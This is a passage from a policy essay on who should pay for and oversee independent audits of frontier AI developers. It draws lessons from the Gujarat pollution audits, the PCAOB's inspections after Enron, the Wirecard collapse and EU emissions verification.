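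A legislator who copies only the pooled fund, or only random assignment, therefore can't cite Gujarat as proof that it will work.

In a second experiment with the board, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists more than doubled a plant's chance of a government inspection. Inspectors cited more violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly, because the extra visits did not find additional extreme polluters or lead to additional costly penalties. This is a warning against judging an AI law by how many audits it produces.

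### Six developers instead of 473 factories

Random assignment does much less to protect auditors' independence when there are few auditors to choose from. More than 30 audit firms worked in the experiment each year. If three qualified auditors covered six frontier developers, each developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same auditor again, and every auditor would know that it might be assigned to any of the developers the next year. Random assignment could also send a firm with no biologist to audit a biological weapons filter.

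Factory readings are also easy to compare. A second engineer can sample the same waste pipe with the same equipment and check the result against a legal limit. But two honest evaluators can disagree about whether an AI risk is "very low", so a bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator might mostly reward conventional opinions. An AI developer also controls nearly everything that an auditor sees, whereas a factory can't easily hide its waste pipe.

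The practice of repeating checks carries over from other industries to AI better than one might expect with so few developers, because a second team can recheck parts of a single audit. Suppose an audit consists of 200 checks, such as drawing a sample of logs or running a test, and the auditor has fudged five of them. A second team that repeats 40 at random has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. The team could recheck most of the facts behind the auditor's judgements this way, but the judgements themselves would still need another expert's opinion. The developer would have to give the second team the same access as the auditor, which it may resist.

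The Gujarat board could also close a factory. The economists expected plants to cut pollution only if that would cost them less than a truthful bad report. An Illinois fine of $1 million may not be enough to give a large AI company a similar incentive.

### Other people who could choose or pay

**A regulator could assign the auditor**, regardless of who pays. The developer could then no longer dismiss an auditor for a harsh report, which is the largest single change available. But auditors would try to please the regulator instead. An official who has publicly called a company safe may not want an audit that contradicts them, and one who dislikes the company could assign its harshest critic. Choosing randomly among qualified firms reduces both dangers but requires more qualified firms than currently exist.

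**A levy on developers could fund a common pool.** Developers could afford this. At the cost per person implied by AVERI's budget, even a permanent team at each of twelve developers would cost about $33 million a year, or $2.8 million per developer. The difficulty is deciding who controls the pool. If the developers' trade body ran it, the companies would be choosing their auditors collectively, and one lenient choice would affect the whole industry.

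**Insurers could pay.** They lose money if they underestimate a risk, which Brundage and colleagues think gives them good reason to want accurate audits. But an insurer has no financial stake in losses above its policy limit. If a policy covers $500 million and a disaster does $20 billion of damage, the insurer bears 2.5% of the loss. Insurers have also been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from cover, and an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it.

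**Investors could pay**, as they do for some credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake, as the inequality predicts. But investors who already own a developer's shares may want to hear about a fault privately and sell before anyone else does. They also have little reason to pay for an investigation of harm to strangers.

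**Government employees could do the audits.** They wouldn't depend on fees, and if a law gave them access, they wouldn't need a developer's invitation. However, governments also buy AI. A government auditor of Anthropic's weapons filter, for example, would have to judge the exemption for the government's own version of Claude.

**Donors already pay** for much of the outside evaluation of frontier models, including METR's. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the evaluators belong to one circle, which grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. He notes that one METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and that the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used to work for OpenAI and then for a charitable funder of AI safety. Bak-Coleman considers claims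 that AI may destroy humanity to be "crank" claims, which gives him his own reasons to distrust the people who fund research on them, but his objection doesn't depend on that view. If the same few donors support most evaluators, an evaluator who disagrees with those donors about which dangers matter may struggle to get funding. Evaluators who rely on those donors might exaggerate a danger as easily as play it down.

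### Examiners inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators. They would report incidents, help assess how the company trains its models and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, alongside a separate principle on testing and auditing.

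Putting examiners inside the company mainly raises *q*, because a developer would find it harder to hide a problem from people who attend its meetings than from a visitor who reads its report. But embedded examiners also have the most to lose from a quarrel, because they share an office with the staff they are judging. In the factory study by Short and colleagues, auditors who returned to a plant reported fewer violations, even though they visited only occasionally. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

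Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true of the present arrangement, but a law could forbid developers from removing their examiners without an official's consent. Amodei's proposal would be much stronger with such a rule, because otherwise a company legally required to have embedded evaluators could still replace the ones it disliked.

Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent, and Bak-Coleman sees the influence of nuclear safety as well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs the inspectors stationed at power plants and moves them after at most seven years. It recovers most of its budget through fees from the industry, so plant operators pay for the inspectors but can't choose or dismiss them.

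Public examiners can still come to depend on the companies they examine. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could leave by switching to a different type of charter. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that the largest payer, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15% of the regulator's revenue. Examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there in about five years, but the regulator rarely forced the bank to correct them. Better access would not have helped, because the examiners had already found the faults. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the regulator two years later.

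### Limits on revenue from one client

Accountants try to prevent this kind of dependence by limiting how much of a firm's income may come from one client. In Britain, a firm generally can't audit a listed company that will regularly supply more than 10% of its fee income, or an unlisted company that will supply more than 15%. The international code of ethics for accountants uses 15% for listed companies. A firm may exceed that limit if another accountant reviews the audit, but it must normally resign after five years over the limit.

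Specialist auditors of frontier AI could hardly meet either limit. An auditor that earned all its income from frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. Only six developers signed the White House accord. Even an auditor that had all six as equal clients would get 16.7% of its income from each, and it would be a monopoly. If three auditors had two equal clients each, every auditor would get 50% of its income from each client.

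Alternatively, an auditor could earn money elsewhere. An auditor that charges a developer $1 million a year needs $9 million from other sources to meet a 10% limit. AVERI's fundraising target works out at $6.5 million a year. An auditor with that total income could take no more than $650,000 from any one developer, which is less than the estimated price of an audit at AAL-2. Auditing AI at banks and hospitals could supply the other income, but it would also take up scarce specialists' time.

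Big firms can easily meet the limits on audit fees and still have other conflicts of interest. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frightened those businesses could hurt its own sales.

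On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 people published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and on a plain reading Accenture doesn't meet that condition. The letter's independence condition rules out pay that depends on findings, but it would still let a developer choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee.

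The limits also cover firms but not the people who sign the audits. Enron supplied less than 1% of its auditor's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the partners who worked on it. A rule for AI auditors could cover the lead auditor too, by forbidding the firm to base that person's pay or promotion on whether the developer renews the contract.

For the first few years, the most realistic version may be the international code's temporary allowance, under which a specialist could exceed 15% if it published the figure and an unconnected evaluator reviewed its work. The review would raise *q* while nobody can do much about *V*.

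### The case for letting the company pay

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, and that it is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. The simplest defence of client payment is that it can start at once. Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership in the same month as Amodei's first essay and gave METR's team access in October. California's agency, by contrast, has until 2028 just to publish its criteria for designating auditors.

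A company may also cooperate more with an auditor it has chosen. Embedded evaluators need engineers to answer awkward questions honestly and to mention systems the evaluators didn't know to ask about. A law can make a developer hand over documents, but it is much harder to make its staff helpful. An auditor the company didn't want might therefore receive everything the law requires and still not learn about the contractor platforms.

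The most ambitious defence is that an auditor's reputation is its main asset. A developer that hires an auditor to reassure customers and investors gains nothing from a firm that nobody believes, so it should prefer a strict one. METR's work for Anthropic gives this some support. METR publicly faulted the evidence for one of Anthropic's risk ratings, and within months Anthropic gave METR more access. For that finding, *p* seems to have been low. But METR had accepted the rating itself, and a finding that delayed a profitable model would be a harder test.

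Evidence from Gujarat offers some support too. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a follow-up by Duflo and colleagues to their experiment, examined how auditors there differed. A few did good work even when plants paid them. They seemed to earn more than the others, though the estimates were imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The economists suggest that hiring a respected auditor made the regulator less suspicious of a plant. Good auditors could therefore stay in business in a corrupt market, but they did not drive out the bad ones.

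Reputation doesn't keep auditors honest when their clients want only the certificate. Most Gujarat plants needed a report to file with the board and bought a cheap one. Developers that hire evaluators voluntarily today presumably want to be believed, but from 2028 Illinois will also require audits of developers that don't care whether they are believed. A lenient audit also hurts the auditor's reputation only if someone discovers it. Suppose an exposed auditor would lose six clients worth $2 million each. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $600,000, which is less than the $800,000 that honesty would cost the auditor in the first example. If there are only three qualified auditors, developers may keep hiring one that they know to be lenient.

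A developer could give up its power to dismiss the auditor and still keep much of the speed and cooperation. It would choose its auditor once, for three years, put the whole fee into an account that someone else controls, and need a regulator's consent to end the contract early. In the inequality, *p* would be close to zero until renewal approached. Banning renewal would also remove the pressure that builds as the contract nears its end, but with only three auditors in the field, a developer would have used them all within nine years.

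## Who checks the auditors, and what has financial auditing taught?

Somebody has to check an auditor's work, no matter who pays the auditor, or readers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. Nobody yet has this job for audits of frontier AI. American accounting firms used to check each other's work through peer review, until one of the largest firms approved Enron's accounts.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

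Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, accepted that the partnerships did not belong in Enron's accounts. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month.

Andersen had the expertise to object to Enron's accounting. A partner in its technical standards group disagreed with some of it, but the team in Houston overruled him. After Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on its audit. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had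 lost its clients. An AI audit with excellent specialists could fail in the same way if the lead auditor can drop a virologist's objection without telling anyone.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It bars accounting firms from selling audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, financial system design and several other services. The lead partner has to leave the audit after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely. A committee of outside directors, rather than the company's managers, now hires the auditor and sets the fee. The act also created a public body to inspect the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

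The company still pays its auditor, so the act relies on the audit committee to keep managers from controlling who is hired. This seems to have worked only partly, judging by interviews with 21 experienced partners at the Big Four accounting firms, summarised by the American Accounting Association. The partners thought committees had become more diligent and independent, but that the chief executive or finance chief often still had the most influence in practice over hiring and firing the auditor. The partners also usually settled contentious questions with managers before the committee heard of them. The White House accord relies on a similar board committee at each AI company. An auditor who found a gap in a weapons filter might likewise agree on the wording of the finding with the safety team before any director saw it.

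### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

Congress set up the board as a nonprofit corporation (PCAOB, 2025). Public companies and brokers fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. Exactly two members must be current or former certified accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority.

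A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a company listed in the United States, and then follow the board's standards. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. They choose some audits at random and others because the risk of error seems high, and the firm has no say in the choice. They read the audit team's working papers and interview its members. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing, and the firm can reply before the board decides whether to publish it.

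The published report names the firm but refers to its clients only by letters, such as "Issuer A". The most serious findings are in Part I.A, which lists audits where the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Criticisms of how the firm controls quality across all its audits stay secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem in that time. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published such criticisms of a firm that had missed this deadline. The delay gives firms a strong reason to improve, but an AI developer could release several models in a year while relying on an auditor whose faults were still secret.

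An inspection finding carries no penalty itself, but inspectors can refer a case to the board's enforcement staff. The board can then fine a firm or an individual, bar a person from audit work, or revoke a firm's registration. Its largest fine, $25 million in 2024, was against KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had cheated on training exams.

KPMG's American firm also cheated on inspections. Former PCAOB employees it had hired obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff revised working papers before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in exams. An overseer of AI auditors would be more exposed to this problem, because its inspectors and the auditors would come from the same few organisations.

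### What a deficiency rate measures

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
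| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Big Four's audit deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). The rate across all firms the PCAOB inspected, including small ones, was 39% in 2024, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

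These are the rates at which auditors did too little to confirm a company's figures, which may still be correct. METR made a similar distinction between a rating and the evidence for it when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Inspectors also tend to choose audits where they expect problems, so the rate among all audits is probably lower.

The six largest firms had about 39 deficient audits among the 312 that the PCAOB inspected in 2025. Only one of the 312 led a company to correct its published accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which sets out the audit industry's view. This is only partly reassuring, because PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's files and what the company has made public, but not the company's own books. Some of the accounts in the other 38 or so deficient audits may contain errors that nobody has looked for.

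### The board's own position in 2026

The steep fall in 2025 has made some people doubt the inspectors. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the probability that chance explains EY's fall from 28% to 5% at 1 in 6,000. If the Big Four's earlier trend had continued, their combined rate would have been 14 to 17%, not 8%.

The calculation rules out luck, assuming that inspectors chose similar audits in both years and judged them in the same way. The improvement could also be real, and EY attributes its own to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates fell sharply at BDO and Grant Thornton too, so favouritism towards the four most powerful firms would explain less of the change, but inspectors could still have become more lenient with all firms.

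Firms can challenge a draft finding with the board and then ask the SEC to review it, and the law keeps both steps secret. The board dated two of the Big Four's reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The CLS Blue Sky Blog commentator suggests the different dates may mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Outsiders can't check, because only the firms and their regulators know what inspectors first wrote.

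The suspicion exists partly because the board has lost much of its political protection. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate dropped the measure. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. According to CFO Dive, the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. In November the board approved a strategy that focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, and a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needed the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August the board was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

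Although the board is shrinking in some areas, it has added five units to its enforcement division. Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, reports that one of them is for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. But the board oversees auditors of public companies and brokers, so it has no general authority over audits of AI risk reports. Its enforcement strategy would also suit those audits badly, because the aim of checking them is to catch a poor audit before a model does any damage.

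### Do inspections improve audits?

The best evidence that they changed anything comes from share prices. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, reasoned that investors who trust a company's accounts more will react more strongly when its profits differ from what analysts expected. They estimated the relationship

price change = *a* + *b* × earnings surprise

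The price change is a share's return over the three days around the announcement, compared with the return expected from the wider market's movement. The surprise is the company's earnings per share minus the analysts' median forecast. If investors find the accounts more credible, *b* should rise, whether the news is good or bad.

The board began with limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003, started full inspections in 2004 and took three years to reach all the small American firms. This let Gipper and colleagues compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors had not. For the large firms, they used a comparison group of foreign companies on American stock exchanges, whose auditors the first inspections did not cover. For the small firms, they compared companies whose auditors were inspected early with those whose auditors were inspected late.

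They found that *b* rose by almost 20%. A surprise that used to move a share price by 1% would now move it by nearly 1.2%. The effect was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients and was even stronger among companies exempt from the act's main rule on auditing internal controls, so other reforms are less likely to explain it. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, but the board did not fund the study.

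The result shows that investors trusted the accounts more, but not whether the accounts became more accurate. It also can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the new standards and penalties, and Gipper and colleagues did not weigh the benefits against the costs. One common complaint is that inspections mostly make auditors produce more documentation.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The board could inspect only some of these auditors, because some governments had refused to let American inspectors into their countries. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a company might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Lamoreaux found this difference both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that didn't.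 But countries that refuse inspectors probably differ from the others in more ways than a statistical model can adjust for.

The effect looks less certain worldwide. Vanstraelen (2026), in *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, used 20 years of data and found some evidence that new oversight boards improve audits, but the result depended on how quality was measured and on the research design. Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors*, which appears to summarize the same research, says more firmly that the boards improved quality. It adds that publishing findings and having enforcement powers seem to explain some of the effect.

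Inspectors give a similar explanation. In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries. A large majority thought auditors often changed their procedures in response to feedback, though inspectors have an obvious interest in believing this. They also said auditors respond to avoid published criticism and enforcement, and some thought auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about quality.

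Investors respond to published inspection findings, at least when they can work out which company a report is about. Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, found that the shares of identifiable companies rose after inspectors found no deficiency in the audit and fell after they found one. There are so few frontier developers that readers would identify "Developer A" at once. Published findings should therefore have more effect in AI, but every criticism of an auditor would also be news about its client, who might lobby to suppress it.

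### Signing by name

Evidence is mixed on whether audits improve when partners sign them personally. Britain began requiring audit partners to sign in their own names around 2009. Carcello and Li (2013) compared British audits before and after the change and found signs of better quality, along with higher fees. Since 2017, American firms have instead had to name the partner in a public filing. Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright (2019) found no consistent improvement from this rule once they compared the affected companies with others.

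The two results may not conflict, because a British partner must sign the audit opinion personally, which could prompt more care than being named in a database, as American partners are. The British change also came during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Illinois requires the lead auditor of an AI risk report to sign it. This costs almost nothing and is probably worth doing, but it can't replace an inspection.

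### What oversight missed at Wirecard

Germany had a public audit regulator when Wirecard, a payments company in the country's main stock index, collapsed in June 2020. Wirecard had claimed to hold €1.9 billion in Philippine bank accounts, but the money did not exist. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about ten years.

An auditor normally confirms a cash balance by writing to the bank. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not obtain confirmation directly from the Singapore bank where Wirecard said it held the money, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. An auditor would make the same mistake by testing a monitoring system on a list of sessions that the system itself produced.

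Journalists and a whistleblower had raised doubts about Wirecard long before it collapsed. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator sided with the company, banning bets against its shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists. The head of the country's audit regulator traded Wirecard shares while his office was investigating EY's audits of the company, and later lost his job because of it.

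By then, the directors had hired a second auditor, KPMG, to investigate the allegations. In April 2020, after about six months, KPMG reported that it could not confirm that revenue from Wirecard's partner companies was real. EY then pressed the Philippine banks for confirmation, and they replied that the documents were false. KPMG was no more expert than EY, but it was investigating a narrower question and had no earlier approvals to defend.

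### Too few firms to punish

In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years, but let it keep its existing clients. Harsher punishment would have been difficult because large companies have few audit firms to choose from.

The American market has the same weakness. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. There were five big firms before Andersen collapsed. When prosecutors investigated KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled for $456 million without a trial, and many observers thought they did so because they feared losing another firm.

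With three qualified auditors for six frontier developers, a regulator that closed one auditor would leave two developers looking for a replacement, and the other two auditors might already be fully booked. The auditors would know this, so a regulator needs penalties short of closure, such as barring one partner, requiring another firm to review the auditor's work for a year, or forbidding new clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that policymakers monitor market concentration and, if necessary, fund training or encourage new firms.

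### What carries over to AI

Several of the PCAOB's methods don't depend on money or accounting, so an overseer of AI auditors could use them too. It could choose which audits to inspect without asking the audit firm, publish what it finds, and require auditors to keep files that an outsider can follow. It could also fault an auditor for giving an opinion without enough evidence, even if the opinion turns out to be right. This matters most when nobody may ever learn whether the opinion was right.

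The Wirecard case also suggests that auditors should get evidence directly from someone outside the company whenever possible. No bank can confirm an AI company's risk rating, but many developers rent computing power, and the provider could tell an auditor how much they used. If the provider's records differ from the developer's, the difference might reveal a training run or an internal tool that the developer hadn't mentioned. This check wouldn't work as well for a developer with its own data centres.

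Accounting rules are much harder to replace. They specify how a company must record a lease or a bad debt, so an inspector can often show that an auditor was wrong. Nobody has written comparable rules for deciding when a risk is "very low".

Financial auditors also set a materiality threshold in money, the size at which an error would matter to readers. They often start from about 5% of profit before tax, which is $100 million for a company that earns $2 billion. An error of $1 million at that company would rarely affect the opinion by itself. But a small safety gap can still be serious. In the hypothetical audit, a filter that skipped only 0.36% of messages gave an attacker who kept trying a good chance of getting past it.

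The biggest difference between financial and AI auditing may be that financial auditing has a long record. Companies publish accounts every year, and some later correct them or go bankrupt, so researchers can check which kinds of audit tend to come before trouble. METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report only in 2025, so an overseer of AI auditors would have to create its own evidence of audit quality by having audits redone.

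### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI that borrows from the PCAOB but differs from it in several ways.

| | PCAOB | Proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit corporation under the SEC | Nonprofit whose standards need final government approval |
| Money | Fees from public companies and brokers | Several different sources |
| Board | Five members whom the SEC appoints | Members whom several governments can appoint and remove, many of them from outside AI and auditing |
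| Inspection | Reads the auditor's files and interviews its staff | May also have another auditor repeat the audit |
| Sanctions | Fines, bans and loss of registration | Fines, referrals to the authorities and loss of accreditation |

A nonprofit could pay more than a government department, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Brundage and colleagues point to bodies that already combine private staff with public authority, such as FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. They also want policy researchers working on the body's design to define the four AI Assurance Levels more rigorously, find measures of audit quality that firms can't easily game, and work out how to inspect auditors effectively.

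Repeat audits are the most promising way to inspect AI auditors. The PCAOB reads an auditor's files, so it can miss anything the auditor never wrote down. A second AI auditor with the same access as the first could test the filter, draw a new sample of logs and judge the same claims without knowing the first auditor's answers. Unless the second audit started soon after the first, the developer would have to preserve the model, settings and records so that both auditors examined the same system.

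One measure that Brundage and colleagues suggest is inter-rater reliability, meaning how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Simple agreement can mislead. Suppose two auditors judge the same 40 claims, each finds 80% of them supported, and they agree on 32. That is 80% agreement. But if each had given out the verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the claims on average. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

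(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The auditors achieved only about three-eighths of the possible agreement beyond chance. An overseer could start by reviewing the eight claims on which they disagreed to see whether one auditor was careless or the criteria were too vague.

Under the proposal, board members from outside the AI and auditing industries would limit the influence of both. Several governments would appoint members, and the money would come from several sources, which would make it harder for any single government to take control. The PCAOB's experience in 2025 and 2026 supports this last safeguard, since one commission was able to replace nearly the whole board and cut its budget.

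However, it would be difficult to build in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove PCAOB members at will, because officials with such powers must answer to the president through the SEC. A body with the power to fine American auditors would probably face the same rule, and Congress is unlikely to let foreign governments choose its members. More realistically, one international body might write the standards and run the repeat audits, while each country's regulator keeps the power to punish.

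### Cost, delay and rules that come too early

An overseer for AI auditors could cost far less than the PCAOB, which has a budget of $350 million and inspected 171 firms in 2024. The AI overseer might have three or four firms to inspect. If six developers each had two audits a year and the overseer repeated a quarter of them at $1 million each, that would cost $3 million. Twenty staff, at the cost per person implied by AVERI's budget, would add $9.3 million. The total would be about $12 million, or about $2 million per developer.

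People are the scarcer resource. An overseer with 20 staff would have more than half as many people as METR lists in technical and operations roles, and most of the overseer's staff would have to come from the evaluators it would inspect. The three repeat audits would need another 144 person-weeks if each were as large as the hypothetical audit. For the first few years, an overseer would both improve audits and reduce the number that could be done.

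Delay is a stronger objection. The PCAOB made its first full inspections about two years after Congress created it, even though it could temporarily adopt the accounting profession's existing standards. At that pace, an AI body that Congress created in 2027 would make its first full inspections in 2029, a year after the Illinois duty begins. To fill the gap, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent reports, at least quarterly, on the number and quality of audits. A body producing these reports could start without a law, but it would have to rely on published audit reports, and a developer could ignore it.

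Rules could also become fixed before anyone knows what works. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues would fix only the broad goals and let the methods change, much as the PCAOB states an auditor's general duties separately from detailed procedures. But broad goals are hard for an inspector to enforce. "Obtain sufficient evidence" works in accounting because decades of detailed practice have established what counts as sufficient. Repeat audits would reduce this problem, since an inspector could ask why one auditor missed a fault that another found, even if no rule specified the test that revealed it.

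### Auditors' liability

The threat of lawsuits from victims gives auditors another reason to be careful. This threat works badly when the damage far exceeds what the auditor can pay. Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks, but only $72.5 million of it came from Andersen's American firm.

Liability can be too small or too large, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose careful work costs an auditor an extra $200,000 a year and cuts its yearly chance of losing a ruinous lawsuit from 1% to 0.5%. If the auditor would have to pay *L* after losing, the extra care saves it an average of 0.005 × *L* a year, which is more than the care costs only if *L* is more than $40 million.

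Now suppose the disaster does $20 billion of damage and the law makes the auditor liable for all of it. Even a careful auditor has an expected loss of 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million a year, on an audit that might bring in $1 million. A large accounting firm would refuse the work. A small evaluator with $5 million in assets might accept, because it can't lose more than it has, but extra care would reduce its expected loss by only $25,000. Unlimited liability would drive away the firms that could pay damages and leave the job to firms with little reason to be careful.

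On these figures, a cap of about $50 million, with compulsory insurance for the same amount, would avoid both problems. The insurer would have to check the auditor's work or charge careless firms more, since otherwise insurance would again remove the incentive to be careful. Germany's cap was too low. When Wirecard collapsed, German law limited a listed company's auditor to €4 million in damages for negligence, and Germany later raised the limit to €16 million.

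A different kind of protection, a safe harbour, shields people from legal action if they follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues want limited legal protection for both auditors and outside researchers, and would also stop developers from suspending testers' accounts. Anyone who relied on the protection would have to show afterwards that they had disclosed faults responsibly and hadn't misused confidential information. A PCAOB for AI could define the good practice that qualifies for protection, but an auditor might then do only what the definition required and skip an unusual test that would have found the fault.

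The case for protecting auditors from lawsuits depends on who is suing. If a developer sues because a harsh report lowered its share price, protecting an honest auditor makes it less risky to report faults. But protecting auditors from disaster victims who sue over a lenient report makes it less risky to hide faults. A legislator could give auditors strong protection against the companies they criticise and still leave them liable, up to an insured limit, to people harmed by a careless approval.

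## What has environmental verification taught?

A firm that checks a factory's greenhouse gas report needs people who understand auditing and people who understand the factory, whereas financial audit teams are mostly accountants. Regulators in Europe and California have written detailed rules for such mixed teams, so these rules are the closest existing model for auditing AI risk reports. The best-documented failures in environmental verification come from carbon credits, where companies sell emission reductions that nobody can measure directly.

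### How a verifier checks an emissions report

Under the EU's emissions trading system, a large polluter must give up one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Allowances cost money, so the company has a reason to underreport its emissions. An accredited outside firm, called a verifier, checks the report each year under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067*.

Suppose a cement works reports 800,000 tonnes. It made 1 million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, and the limestone gave off 0.53 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of clinker. It also burned 120,000 tonnes of coal, which released 2.25 tonnes each:

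1,000,000 × 0.53 + 120,000 × 2.25 = 800,000

The verifier first establishes which kilns, dryers and generators count as part of the works. A government authority has already approved the company's monitoring plan, which lists these sources and how the company measures each one. The verifier visits the site to check whether the list is complete and the meters work. It can skip a visit at some small or simple plants, but never in its first year there or after two years without one.

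Next, the verifier traces the reported data back to the original meter readings, repeats the calculations and compares the figures with outside records, such as coal suppliers' invoices. If a sample contains an error, the verifier asks what caused it and decides whether to check more. The contract must let the verifier charge for this extra time. This rule makes sense for AI audits too, because an auditor on a fixed fee loses money by investigating a problem further.

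To decide how much to check, a verifier considers how likely a figure is to be wrong, how likely the company's own controls are to miss the error, and how likely the verifier is to miss it too. Auditors often multiply the three. If the chances are 20%, 50% and 10%, the chance of approving a wrong figure is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. If the company's controls miss 90% of errors instead of 50%, the verifier has to cut its own miss rate to about 5.6% to keep the overall chance at 1%.

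An error is normally material if it exceeds 5% of reported emissions, or 2% at plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. For the cement works, 2% is 16,000 tonnes. If the invoices show another 8,000 tonnes of coal, burned in a dryer that the report left out, the error is 18,000 tonnes of emissions. The company can correct it and get a clean opinion; otherwise the verifier must report a material misstatement. The verifier can also conclude that it had too little evidence to give an opinion.

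A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which the Commission defines as high but not absolute. The verifier states positively that the report is free from material misstatement. Companies that publish their emissions voluntarily often buy limited assurance instead. The verifier then does less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest a material error. A short AI evaluation that finds no evidence of a dangerous ability supports only this weaker kind of statement.

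### What the team must know

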